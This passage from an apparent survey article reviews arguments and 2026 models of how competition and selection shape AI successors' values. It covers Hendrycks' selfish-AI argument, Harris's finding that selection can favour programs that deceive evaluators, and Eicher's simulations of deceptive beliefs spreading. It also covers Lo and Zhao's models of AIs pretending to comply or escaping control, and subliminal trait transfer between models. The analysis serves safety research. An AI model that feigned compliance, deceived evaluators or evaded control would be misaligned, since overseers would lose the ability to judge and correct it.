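The author bases the 10% figure on a comparison with our own origins, not on a calculation. The author expects competition to weed out fanatics such as paperclip maximizers, which must spend effort ensuring that every successor shares their exact goal. The winners would come from a process somewhat like the one that produced humans, so the author thinks their lives and projects would probably have some value. But they would still be strangers to us, so the author expects much less from them than from us.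 An average of 10% could mean that such a future is certain to be mediocre, or that it has a one in ten chance of being as good as ours and is otherwise worthless.

In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop (2025), Beren Millidge argued that human values are not arbitrary, because they evolved through competition for limited resources. Other minds that compete might therefore come to value some of the same things, which offers some support for a higher figure. But competition does not always produce such values, since it also produced parasites such as tapeworms. Much of human kindness probably comes from long childhoods and life in small groups, and AIs that copy themselves as adults would have neither.

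*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* attributes low estimates to the stereotype of the paperclip maximizer, which its author thinks has shaped many people's intuitions. This criticism applies less to the 10% figure, which is already based on the assumption that such machines lose.

The figure also depends on how good a human future would be. Christiano guessed in 2013 that, judged by his own values, a future that followed a mixture of humanity's long-term interests might be ten times worse than one that followed his. MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be, but he has since revised his view because of arguments he discusses in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. If humans would achieve 10% of the value possible and the AIs a tenth of that, replacing the human future with the AIs' would lose nine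 percentage points, while at least 90 would be lost in either case.

### What creators may do about it

Hanson suggests that since we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us, we shouldn't force ours on our descendants. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad to have their own values. Even beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented them from wanting that. He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad they had left us alone. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, a law that preserved slavery forever would have been a mistake even by his own standards.

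Carlsmith also denies that choosing who will exist is a kind of brainwashing. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts it to another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. This does not brainwash Sally, because she never exists.

This defence does not cover changes to an AI that already exists and may have interests of its own. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. A developer who retrains such an AI to want something else does to it what the person with the boulder avoided doing to Sally.

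Creators who are sure of their values could try to make them permanent now. If this worked, it would protect best against drift, but it would also preserve every mistake in those values. It would also put the creators in the position of C. S. Lewis's Conditioners, who decide what later generations will value. Other people who are just as sure of different values would have the same reason to try.

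A more cautious policy is to keep options open while people work out what they want. Christiano prefers aligned AI to even a promising successor because people who keep control can still hand it over later. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests temporary bans on claiming resources in space, treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, and limits on how much power any one country or company gains from AI.

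The paper also shows how an attempt to make the world safer can close off options. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but its permanent restrictions would make all later civilization 5% less valuable. If an unrestricted future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, so the small gain in safety would not justify the loss.

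Delay has its own risks. A competitor may refuse to wait, and those who wait may change their values because of clever persuasion instead of good arguments. A dictator might also decide never to learn what is good, to keep his present aims.

People who can't agree could share the future. If one group mainly wants to preserve the Earth and another wants as many happy people as possible anywhere in space, both can have nearly everything they want. Sharing works less well when two groups want the same resources, and it may fail entirely if one group would use its share to do something that others find monstrous, such as creating minds in order to hurt them. Sharing also requires lasting protection for small shares, or competition will eventually end the arrangement.

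The remaining choice is to accept change. Lantz designed Universal Paperclips, a computer game in which the player is an AI that turns the universe into paperclips. Humans barely resist, and the serious opponents are the Drifters, which descend from the player's own machines but have different values. Lantz thinks the Drifters are the game's heroes, if it has any, because they keep changing, though he says this is not a moral claim.

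Some people accept change because they expect it to turn out well. Christiano argued in 2013 that natural selection favours patience, so the far future will belong largely to people who cared about it. He also thought most people's long-term wishes were fairly decent. *Should we expect the future to be good* replies that even if people with our values had unusual influence, it is unclear whether they would make the future good.

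Hanson's acceptance is harder to explain, because he expects our descendants' values to appal us and doesn't think better reasoning will have produced them. Carlsmith asks why anyone should welcome that. One answer is that people should sometimes let others go their own way even when the result is bad, as the father does with his daughter. But the daughter has her own life to lead, whereas nobody would benefit from our restraint if our heirs turned out to be factories that felt nothing.

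## Models of selection among AIs that design their successors

Creators who know which values they want to pass on may still fail if AIs with other values spread faster. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that competition will probably favour selfish AIs. In 2026 several researchers modelled parts of this argument using mathematics and simulations. Their results depend heavily on who decides which AIs to copy and how well they can judge those AIs.

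### Wild evolution or breeding

The first of Hendrycks' two premises is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Selection requires only that agents vary, that their successors resemble them, and that some agents spread more than others. Companies already build many different AIs, imitate the successful ones and drop the rest.

The second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that expands AIs' influence at humans' expense. An AI can be selfish in this sense without intending to be. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of an AI that helps people build a more intelligent AI that happens to be harder for them to understand.

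Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI may rarely break the law, but it has an option the other lacks, so Hendrycks expects it to do better and other companies to copy it. As AIs make fewer mistakes, companies also check the AIs' work less. Once AIs develop the next AIs, people also lose influence over the drives of later generations. A few well-behaved AIs would not prevent this, because less scrupulous ones would outcompete them.

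Selection favours whatever behaviour is most profitable, which may or may not be selfish, so the example depends on how well the law works. If a crime earns $10 million but carries a one-in-five chance of a $100 million fine, it loses $10 million on average, and companies will copy the law-abiding AI instead.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that evolution becomes less like natural selection in the wild as intelligent agents direct more of it. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people choose the traits they want, such as obedience. A Human Progress essay gives the example of dogs, most of which are friendly because breeders selected ruthlessly against aggression. Companies might therefore produce docile AIs even in a fiercely competitive market, if that is what customers want to buy.

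Boudry and Friederich don't deny that selection can work on software. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls blind selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures, in computers as well as in nature. He finds this worry better founded than the argument that any sufficiently intelligent AI will protect itself. He also says in the forum post *The Selfish Machine* that Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is, so their reply is not simply the work of two optimists.

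Breeders select for traits they can see. A breeder who judged dogs only while their owners were watching might produce dogs that bite when the owners leave. Breeders may also select for traits they would not want on reflection. Judges at dog shows liked flat faces, for example, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. Unlike dogs, AIs may also increasingly design their own successors.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) doubts that today's language models have anything that selection could make selfish. Organisms have a drive to maintain themselves because those without one died. Language models produce answers for people and take their goals from users' prompts, so he thinks they have no motive of their own to survive or dominate.

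But a lineage can spread without any such motive. Seedless bananas have none, yet they grow across the tropics because farmers plant them. Heylighen's account also suggests that an AI would face some of the pressures that gave organisms their drives if it had to earn the money for its own electricity and repairs.

### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found an equation around 1970 that separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect inheritance. Let *z* be an AI's alignment score, from 0 to 1, and let its fitness be the average number of successors it leaves. Its relative fitness *w* is its fitness divided by the population's average. From one generation to the next, the population's mean score changes by

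Δ(mean *z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + mean(*w* × Δ*z*)

The first term, a covariance, is negative if AIs with low scores leave more successors. In the second term, Δ*z* is the difference between a parent's score and its successor's, and *w* gives more weight to parents with more successors.

Suppose half the AIs have fitness 1.2 and an alignment score of 0.5, and the other half have fitness 1.0 and a score of 0.9. The mean score is 0.70 and the mean fitness is 1.1. The covariance between fitness and score is −0.02, which divided by the mean fitness is about −0.018, so if every successor has its parent's score, the mean score falls to about 0.68. If each handover also lowers the score by 0.05, the mean falls to about 0.63.

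After ten generations of selection alone, the less aligned type makes up 86% of the population and the mean score is 0.56. Selection alone can never push the mean below 0.5, the score of the less aligned type. When the loss at each handover is included, the mean after ten generations is about 0.06. In this example, most of the drop comes from poor copying rather than competition.

Breeders can act on both terms. They can copy aligned AIs more often, which changes the covariance, or correct each successor before releasing it. A correction of 0.02 at each handover would more than cancel the effect of selection here. However, the equation only shows how given fitnesses and copying errors combine. It doesn't predict their values.

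The trait *z* can be fitness itself. If successors are exact copies, the second term is zero and the first is the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. This can't be negative, so average fitness never falls, as the statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1930. In the example, it rises from 1.10 to about 1.11.

This guarantee no longer holds when copying is imperfect. A very successful type may leave mostly poor offspring and lose to a mediocre type whose offspring do almost as well as their parents. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because the mediocre type sits on a broad plateau of fitness instead of a narrow peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

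### Harris's tree of designs

Mutations in DNA are usually small and random, but an AI could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) therefore represents AI evolution as an endlessly branching tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with a fixed probability. In the model, no lineage ever returns to an earlier design. Many new designs are possible, since the number of programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, though nearly all of these programs would crash or do nothing useful.

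In this model, programs design their successors, and people decide how much computing power those successors get. A program's fitness is the amount its successors receive. People can refuse to run a successor, but they can't make a program propose a better one.

What matters in the long run is how fast a program's whole line of descent grows. If *Z*(*s*) is the size of a program's lineage after *s* generations, starting from 1, Harris defines its lineage exponent as

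*g* = the limit of *Z*(*s*)<sup>1/*s*</sup> as *s* grows

A lineage's exponent is the average factor by which it multiplies per generation in the long run. Suppose program A has fitness 3, but all its descendants have fitness 1. Program B has fitness 1, but its descendants all have fitness 1.5. A's lineage triples at once and then stops growing, so its exponent is 1. B's lineage doesn't grow at first, but it overtakes A's by the fourth generation, and its exponent is 1.5. The performance of A and B themselves would not have been enough to predict this.

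A successor's exponent can't be higher than its parent's, because the parent's lineage includes the successor's. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has fitness 1, and each successor is equally likely to be fitter or less fit than its parent, by 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. If a lineage's first step is down, its fitness can never exceed 1, but if the first step is up, its fitness can approach 2. Every lineage that takes even one step down eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population. Early design choices can therefore decide which lineages survive much later.

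Fitness need not rise. Suppose each program can design only one successor, which is always worse than the program that designed it. People can then choose only between running the worse program and running nothing. Harris admits it seems odd that an intelligent AI would design a worse successor, but a lineage might have to pass through worse designs to reach much better ones.

He found that fitness does rise to its maximum if two conditions hold. First, there must be an upper limit to the fitness that programs can reach. Second, every program must have at least some minimum chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more locked copies.

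For example, suppose η is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 in each generation. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. At least 10% of the successors of unlocked programs with a higher fitness join this locked group, so the number left outside it multiplies by at most 1.8. The locked group therefore takes over, and the same argument works for 1.99 or any other figure below 2.

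Almost every program running is then a locked copy, so most of the population has stopped redesigning itself. This is a kind of goal preservation, but the preserved goals are whichever ones the best-funded programs happened to have. A weaker condition, that each program has some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, doesn't guarantee this result, and average fitness may rise and fall forever. Without an upper limit on fitness, even locking may not guarantee it, because new programs can be so successful that they vastly outnumber all the older copies while most of their own successors fail.

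High fitness also doesn't guarantee that programs are good for people. If one badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe, people would still be at risk even if almost all the others had reached maximum fitness.

Harris considered what happens when people reward deception without knowing it. Suppose a program's fitness is its real ability plus its skill at deceiving evaluators, and that ability can reach at most 10 and deception at most 3. Under locking, total fitness approaches 13. A program can reach 13 only with the maximum of both, so the population becomes as able and as deceptive as possible.

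This result depends on three assumptions: the two contributions add together, programs can improve one without affecting the other, and the locking condition holds. If a program had to give up two points of ability for each point of deception, the most successful programs would be honest. Harris recommends allocating resources by performance on objective tasks, since flattery has no effect on a test that involves no human judgment. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the test, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular. But objective tests are easiest to write for abilities such as mathematics and hardest for many of the qualities people want in a successor.

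The model leaves out much of what self-designing AIs might do. Its programs can't communicate, form alliances, respond to human behaviour or combine parts of two designs. In practice, AIs that could read the rules for allocating computing power might change what they build to benefit from those rules.

### Simulating selection by an imperfect test

Harris's evaluators may be deceived, but his theorem doesn't show how much a better test would help. Eicher (2026) studied this with simulated populations of models in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one score for how good it looks on an alignment test and another for its true value to the world. A deceptive belief looks good but has a negative true value.

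The chance that a model has offspring is proportional to *e*<sup>*βF*</sup>, where *F* is its test score and *β* is the strength of selection. The model's true value has no direct effect on this chance. A model that scores 0.1 more than another is about 1.1 times as likely to reproduce when *β* is 1, and about 4.5 times as likely when *β* is 15.

In the simplest version, offspring are exact copies of their parents. Eicher varied the correlation between how good beliefs look and how good they are, running 50 simulations for each setting. With no correlation, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from a quarter before selection to about 35% at the end. With a perfect correlation, no beliefs were deceptive at the end. As the correlation increased from zero to perfect, true value rose from about −0.03 to 0.40, but average test scores stayed near 0.4, so it would have been hard to tell from the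 scores alone which population was harmful.

The final share of deceptive beliefs in these populations stayed between 19% and 21% at every selection strength tested. Since no new beliefs could appear, stronger selection mainly made the populations settle sooner.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters, which he called benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the starting beliefs, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive, compared with 55% when it supplied half. The rise from 10% to 32% probably exaggerates the effect of selection, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster also look good but have a negative value, so they counted as deceptive from the start.

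Random mutation, which replaces some inherited beliefs with others from the pool, gave selection more variation to act on. Under the strongest selection, it raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but true value did not improve. In the populations with mutation, true value fell slightly as selection grew stronger, from −0.058 under the weakest selection to −0.083 under the strongest.

Eicher compared a baseline testing process with several modified versions. "Adaptive tests" replace some questions as the population changes, for example to target common deceptive beliefs. In the "improving evaluators" version, the link between how good a belief looks and how good it is gradually strengthens.

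| Change from the baseline | Test score | True value | Share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive tests alone | No significant change | −0.060 | Not given |
| Improving evaluators alone | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −0.044 |
| Both, with mutation | No significant change | +0.122 | −0.087 |

Combining all three changes worked best, cutting the share of deceptive beliefs by almost nine percentage points without lowering test scores. But Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. Adaptive tests alone made things worse, perhaps because they disrupted the population before it could adjust.

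Deceptive beliefs spread in these simulations because reproduction depends only on test results. Outside the simulations, people also notice damage, so a model that passed every test and then emptied its users' bank accounts would soon lose its customers. The simulated beliefs also have fixed values that add up, whereas a real model's honesty might depend on how several of its traits work together. The simulations' effect sizes are not estimates for real AIs.

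### Copies that fail together

Copies of the same AI can all make the same mistake at once, which changes what selection favours. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) consider an agent whose copies must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. People reward finishing the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. Within a generation, they reward the same choice in every copy, and copies that made the other choice leave no successors.

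A single copy does best by always choosing the task, because it then succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time people reward conduct, so it has only an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. A lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. If each successful copy leaves two successors, this lineage grows by about 21% per generation in the long run, while one that divides its copies equally doesn't grow.

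A mixed lineage has an advantage only because all its copies share one verdict. If each copy were judged separately, bad luck would average out and a lineage would do best to send every copy to the task. In practice, companies rarely discard every copy of an AI after one kind of failure. They are more likely to fix the fault and keep using the AI, so the pressure to diversify may be much weaker than in the model.

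A training environment that rewards only finished tasks favours lineages that always choose the task. Those lineages may do very badly when they later meet people who care about conduct. Brennan and colleagues therefore propose "socialization", in which an agent keeps count of what people reward in each situation and adjusts its choices to match.

Later training can undo this. Suppose an agent has seen people reward good conduct 100 times in some situation and never reward the task. If it starts with no preference and weighs all its experience equally, it will break the rule about 1% of the time. After 25 rounds of training that reward only the task, it will break the rule about 20% of the time, and after 100 rounds, half the time. If it had seen good conduct rewarded 1,000 times, it would take 1,000 rounds to reach half. An agent that forgets older experience would change sooner.

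A built-in prohibition would not wear away like this, but nobody could correct it through experience if it were a mistake. Socialization has the opposite weakness, because the agent learns whatever people reward, including flattery. Brennan and colleagues found that training targets and memory also mattered in small neural networks, but this doesn't show that large language models learn the same way.

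### Helpfulness as insurance

Lo and Zhao use shared failures to examine Samuel Butler's conjecture that machines would treat humans kindly because the machines depended on them. In their model, a unit of AI computing power can use all its resources to make more copies of its lineage, or give up a fraction *c* of those resources to provide a service to people. They call the second choice aligned. The word refers only to behaviour, so an AI can be aligned in this sense without caring about anyone.

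Occasionally, with probability *p* in each AI generation, a failure hits every copy in a lineage, perhaps because of a flaw in their shared code or the loss of a data centre. People then restore some of the copies. Helpfulness puts a lineage at a disadvantage in ordinary times, but if people favour the copies that helped them, it also makes the lineage more likely to survive such a failure.

Selection favours helpfulness only if people direct their help towards the AIs that helped them, rather than towards AIs in general. If helpful AIs make people richer and more numerous, people can afford to restore more AIs of every kind, including selfish ones. The selfish lineages then share a benefit that the helpful ones used their own resources to produce.

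Let *s* be the accuracy of this targeting, where 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. Let *a* be a lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. If people offer only restoration and no other reward, the share of aligned behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1)

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The first part is the value of the insurance. The second part subtracts the protection a lineage can get without helping anyone, either because people restore selfish AIs by mistake or because the lineage restores itself.

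Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of an AI's resources. Even with perfect targeting and no self-restoration, selection favours aligned behaviour only 20% of the time. This falls to about 15% if targeting is 95% accurate, and to zero if accuracy is at or below the first threshold, about 86%.

The second threshold is for self-restoration, or how much a lineage can do for itself compared with what people can do for it. With perfect targeting, a lineage is aligned about 10% of the time when this ratio is a tenth, and selection favours no alignment at all once it reaches about a fifth. Helping people can therefore stop benefiting AIs before they become fully independent.

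Rewarding AIs for good behaviour in ordinary times can work much better. If the expected reward makes up for the resources an AI gives up by helping, selection favours full alignment, however rare failures are. With 95% accuracy, an AI that gives up 10% of its normal resources to help would need a reward of just over 11% of those resources. So the model's results are bleak mainly when people offer only rescue.

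### How the protection can disappear

Lo and Zhao also show how selection can undermine both conditions. A lineage can put resources into its own ability to recover. Once a unit of resources protects the lineage more this way than through helping people, it does best to switch completely, and alignment drops abruptly to zero. Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect without any new technology. If the number doubles and people's capacity to restore AIs stays the same, each AI can expect half as much help, so its own abilities matter more.

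The people in the model may also stop targeting. Finding out which AIs are helpful takes effort, and if everyone benefits equally, those who make the effort do worse than those who don't. In the model, these careful people then become rarer until selection among AIs no longer favours helpfulness. They can survive if they keep some of the benefit for themselves, but usually only if there are enough of them at the start. Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as an inherited trait, which is doubtful. In reality, a government or an insurance company could pay inspectors to do the work.

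Selection may favour some alignment, but too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative, and assumed that AIs could not restore themselves. The favoured share of aligned behaviour was high enough to sustain humans in only 2.4% of the combinations. Adding a reward of 20% in ordinary times raised this to 36.4%. These figures depend on the ranges chosen and are not probabilities of human survival.

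Butler was therefore right that dependence can make machines kind, but it does so only if people can tell which machines are kind and favour those. Complete dependence can also keep humanity alive even if the AIs aren't kind. If AIs can't recover without people, they can't drive humans to extinction in the model, because their own numbers collapse as humans decline. In one simulation, the human population falls, the AI population crashes, humans recover, and AIs begin to grow again.

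If AIs can instead restore themselves well enough, the model can end in either growth or decline of the human population. A growing population can offer more help, which makes alignment more valuable and helps the population grow further. Decline can reinforce itself in the same way. With one set of parameters and the same starting populations, growth prevailed within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 simulations, which differed only in when failures occurred.

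The insurance argument assumes that copies in a lineage choose independently, so that some help people while others don't. But copies of one model may well act alike. If they all make the same choice in each generation, selection favours either full alignment or none. In the earlier example with perfect targeting, the lineage then stops helping people once it can do about 0.6% as much for itself as people can do for it, instead of about 20%.

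The model also depends on failures that wipe out every copy of an AI, with nobody restoring it. A company with a backup in another country can restart its AI in an afternoon, whether or not the AI was ever helpful. Lo and Zhao have no record of such failures to estimate their frequency from, and they present their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

### What happens when restrictions end

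Besides offering help, people can for now decide which AIs to deploy and restrict any that behave selfishly. In another version of their model, Lo and Zhao let people impose a penalty that removes a fraction of the copies an AI could otherwise make. The evaluators misjudge one AI in ten. Complying with people's wishes reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending to comply reduces it by 15%, and escaping human control reduces it by 20%.

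In this example, selfish AIs grow fastest under a 10% penalty, compliant AIs under a 30% penalty, and AIs that only pretend to comply under a 90% penalty. Harsh penalties hurt compliant AIs because evaluators sometimes punish them by mistake, whereas the model assumes that pretenders always pass. Compliant AIs therefore grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If evaluators never made mistakes, this range would have no upper limit.

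Pretenders look aligned as long as the restrictions last. When the restrictions end, people may think the AIs have suddenly turned against them, although the AIs were selfish all along.

Real compliance can also fade once AIs no longer need permission to multiply. Suppose people restore AIs without regard to their behaviour, and helping reduces an AI's growth by 5% in each AI generation. Lo and Zhao estimate that there are between 25 and 120 AI generations in one human generation. With 50, the ratio of aligned to selfish AIs falls to 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, of its starting value in one human generation. A population that was 99% aligned when restrictions ended would be 88% aligned after one human generation, 37% after two and 4% after three.

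Selection can favour selfish AIs only if some are present when restrictions end, or appear later. If every AI were equally aligned and copied itself perfectly, there would be no differences to select between. But a successor with a new design could easily reintroduce selfish behaviour.

Erosion is slower if people keep favouring helpful AIs to some extent. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases, again with 50 AI generations per human generation. The average share of aligned behaviour was still at least 87% during the first human generation after restrictions ended, but it then fell towards final levels of 48%, 38% and 20%, typically taking between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to them. In the last case, the final share was too low for humans to survive, but people who checked on their AIs 25 years after lifting the restrictions would have seen little wrong.

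## What current AI models pass on to their successors

The models of Harris and of Lo and Zhao concern AIs that design or copy their own successors. In 2026 people still make most of the decisions about designing and copying AIs, but existing AI models already shape new ones through training data, imitation, merged weights and code. Researchers can now follow a trait from one AI model to the next, sometimes for ten generations or more.

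### How one model shapes the next

Developers often have an existing model write questions, answers and worked examples, then train a new model on them. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) reports that such text makes up over 98% of the data in some documented cases of alignment training. An older model may also rank a newer one's answers, so its preferences affect which behaviour the developers reinforce.

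In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. The student may learn from text the teacher wrote, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which carry more information.

Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. By 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than three million models. Gilestro notes that most are adaptations, distillations or merges of a few originals.

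AI systems also write much of the code that AI companies use. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review it. That figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how much AI contributes to training new models.

Distillation and merging come closest to passing on goals directly, because the new model's behaviour comes straight from its parents. Training data generated by an older model passes on goals only if it reflects that model's tendencies. Code written by a model can affect a successor's goals if it changes how a company trains or tests the successor, but most code does neither. In all these cases, people choose the parents, remove data they dislike and test the result. This gives them less control than it might seem to, because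 they can only remove what they notice.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An experimenter tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then asks it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. The experimenter trains the student on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without mentioning cats, then asks it for its favourite animal.

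The student may then name cats far more often than before. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and that a little training gives the teacher its trait by changing its weights by Δ. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* gives the effect of each weight on each output. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to *J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is proportional to

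Δ · *J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|<sup>2</sup>

which can't be negative. Whatever the prompts are about, imitation never moves the student away from what the teacher learned, and usually moves it a little closer. The theorem doesn't say how large the effect will be, and it doesn't cover models that started with different weights.

Some of the signal is simply how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the small model Pythia-160M, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family. A person reading the lists one at a time would be unlikely to notice that certain numbers appear slightly more often.

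*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that process images. Student models picked up preferences for animals and faces, and the effect grew stronger with more training data. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers tested 30 traits and found that related ones form clusters, so a teacher with one trait may also pass on others in the same cluster.

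### When the transfer fails

Subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student model on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. They used Qwen's default system prompt, a short opening text that states what the model is. When tested with the same system prompt, the student named wolves in 50% of its answers. Without a system prompt, it named them in 13%, compared with 9% before training.

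Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues later produced the effect in Pythia-160M while training all the weights, so full training doesn't always prevent it.

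Models also pass on simple preferences more easily than opinions. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method gave a meaningful result in only one of four models and failed to pass on the belief that AI is superior to humans. That belief resembles a goal more than a liking for cats does, so these experiments are weaker evidence about goals than about tastes.

Whether a model passes on its preferences also depends on whether the student shares its ancestry. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether a liking for cats, dogs or tigers could be passed between OLMo and Qwen. Qwen students with an OLMo teacher named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before training, and the other results were similarly weak. If this held generally, a company could stop models from passing preferences to their successors by training each new model from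 fresh weights.

Tang and colleagues found that a student is less likely to pick up its teacher's bias when the two start from different weights, but some students still do. They counted a student as affected if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every comparison student with an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students were affected, and the median rise in probability among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% were affected, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

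Those students learned from number lists. When students learned from the teacher's word probabilities instead, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on the preference more strongly than a teacher built from the student's own base model. The preference transferred partly because the teacher gave animal words a higher probability even where no animal appeared in the text. Removing animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer. Developers commonly use word probabilities to train small models from large ones, so this result may matter more in practice than the one with number lists.

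### A trait over ten generations

In August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* noted that research on subliminal learning had focused on a single step, and suggested testing whether traits last for several steps. The next month, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues reported a ten-step experiment in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*.

In one experiment, researchers trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that named the owl, had it write 30,000 number lists, and removed any that contained words. They then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the remaining lists. That copy wrote the lists for the next fresh copy, and so on, so only the lists connected one generation to the next.

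When the researchers asked each model to choose an animal, the first model always mentioned owls. Its student did so in 56% of answers and the tenth generation in 21%, averaged over three lineages. The original Qwen never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

Vo and colleagues also measured the models' internal activity. Owl training shifts this activity in a certain direction, and in one of the later layers the tenth generation still had 57% of the first model's shift. Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the shift was still there. When the researchers added a student's shift to the original Qwen, it mentioned owls in 19% of answers even without that prompt. A control lineage with no owl training had almost no such shift, and adding that lineage's shift to Qwen produced no mentions of owls. A developer who tested only the students' answers,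 without the default prompt, would have missed the trait.

These three lineages are not typical, because the researchers chose two of the three first models for how much of their output passed the filter. Among eight first models that all mentioned owls every time, the share of output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One answered mostly in words, so little of its output remained to train its students, and the trait died out.

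The owl preference faded, but other traits might grow. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and harmful advice. In its experiments, successors learned from answers or documents that could openly show the trait. When each generation started again from the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded, in some cases over 20 rounds. In the experiments with documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs.

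In the experiments with answers, traits usually grew by chance. Superstitious optimism grew strongly in one run, but none of ten repeats with new random seeds reproduced this. By the end of the original run, the answers also consisted mostly of lucky emojis.

Traits grew much more reliably when each generation kept its parent's weights and learned to prefer the parent's answers over the original model's. A trait fades away if each copy keeps 90% of its parent's level, but it grows until something stops it if each round adds five points to that level. Restarting each round from the original model removed nearly all the growth.

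In this experiment the researchers always favoured the newer model's answers. If a company kept updating a real model on user ratings, users who like flattery could push it in the same way. Human direction can therefore move a lineage away from its starting point as well as keep it there.

### What retraining and merging lose

Models that learn from earlier models' output also tend to lose whatever is rare, a process called model collapse. Gilestro compares it to rare surnames disappearing from small villages by chance.

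In his basic model, an AI's knowledge is a set of items with different frequencies. Each child learns from *n* samples of its parent's output and copies the frequencies it finds there. Let *H* be the chance that two randomly drawn items differ. If it starts at *H*<sub>0</sub>, its expected value after *t* generations is

*H*<sub>0</sub>(1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*t*</sup>

With 200 samples per generation, half the diversity has gone after about 138 generations, although nothing selects against any item.

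If people add *m* real samples to each generation's training data, and *m* is much smaller than *n*, diversity settles at about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation keeps 67% of that diversity and ten keep 95%, however much AI output the training data contains. The real data repeatedly draws the lineage back to a fixed centre, as human nature may do for cultures.

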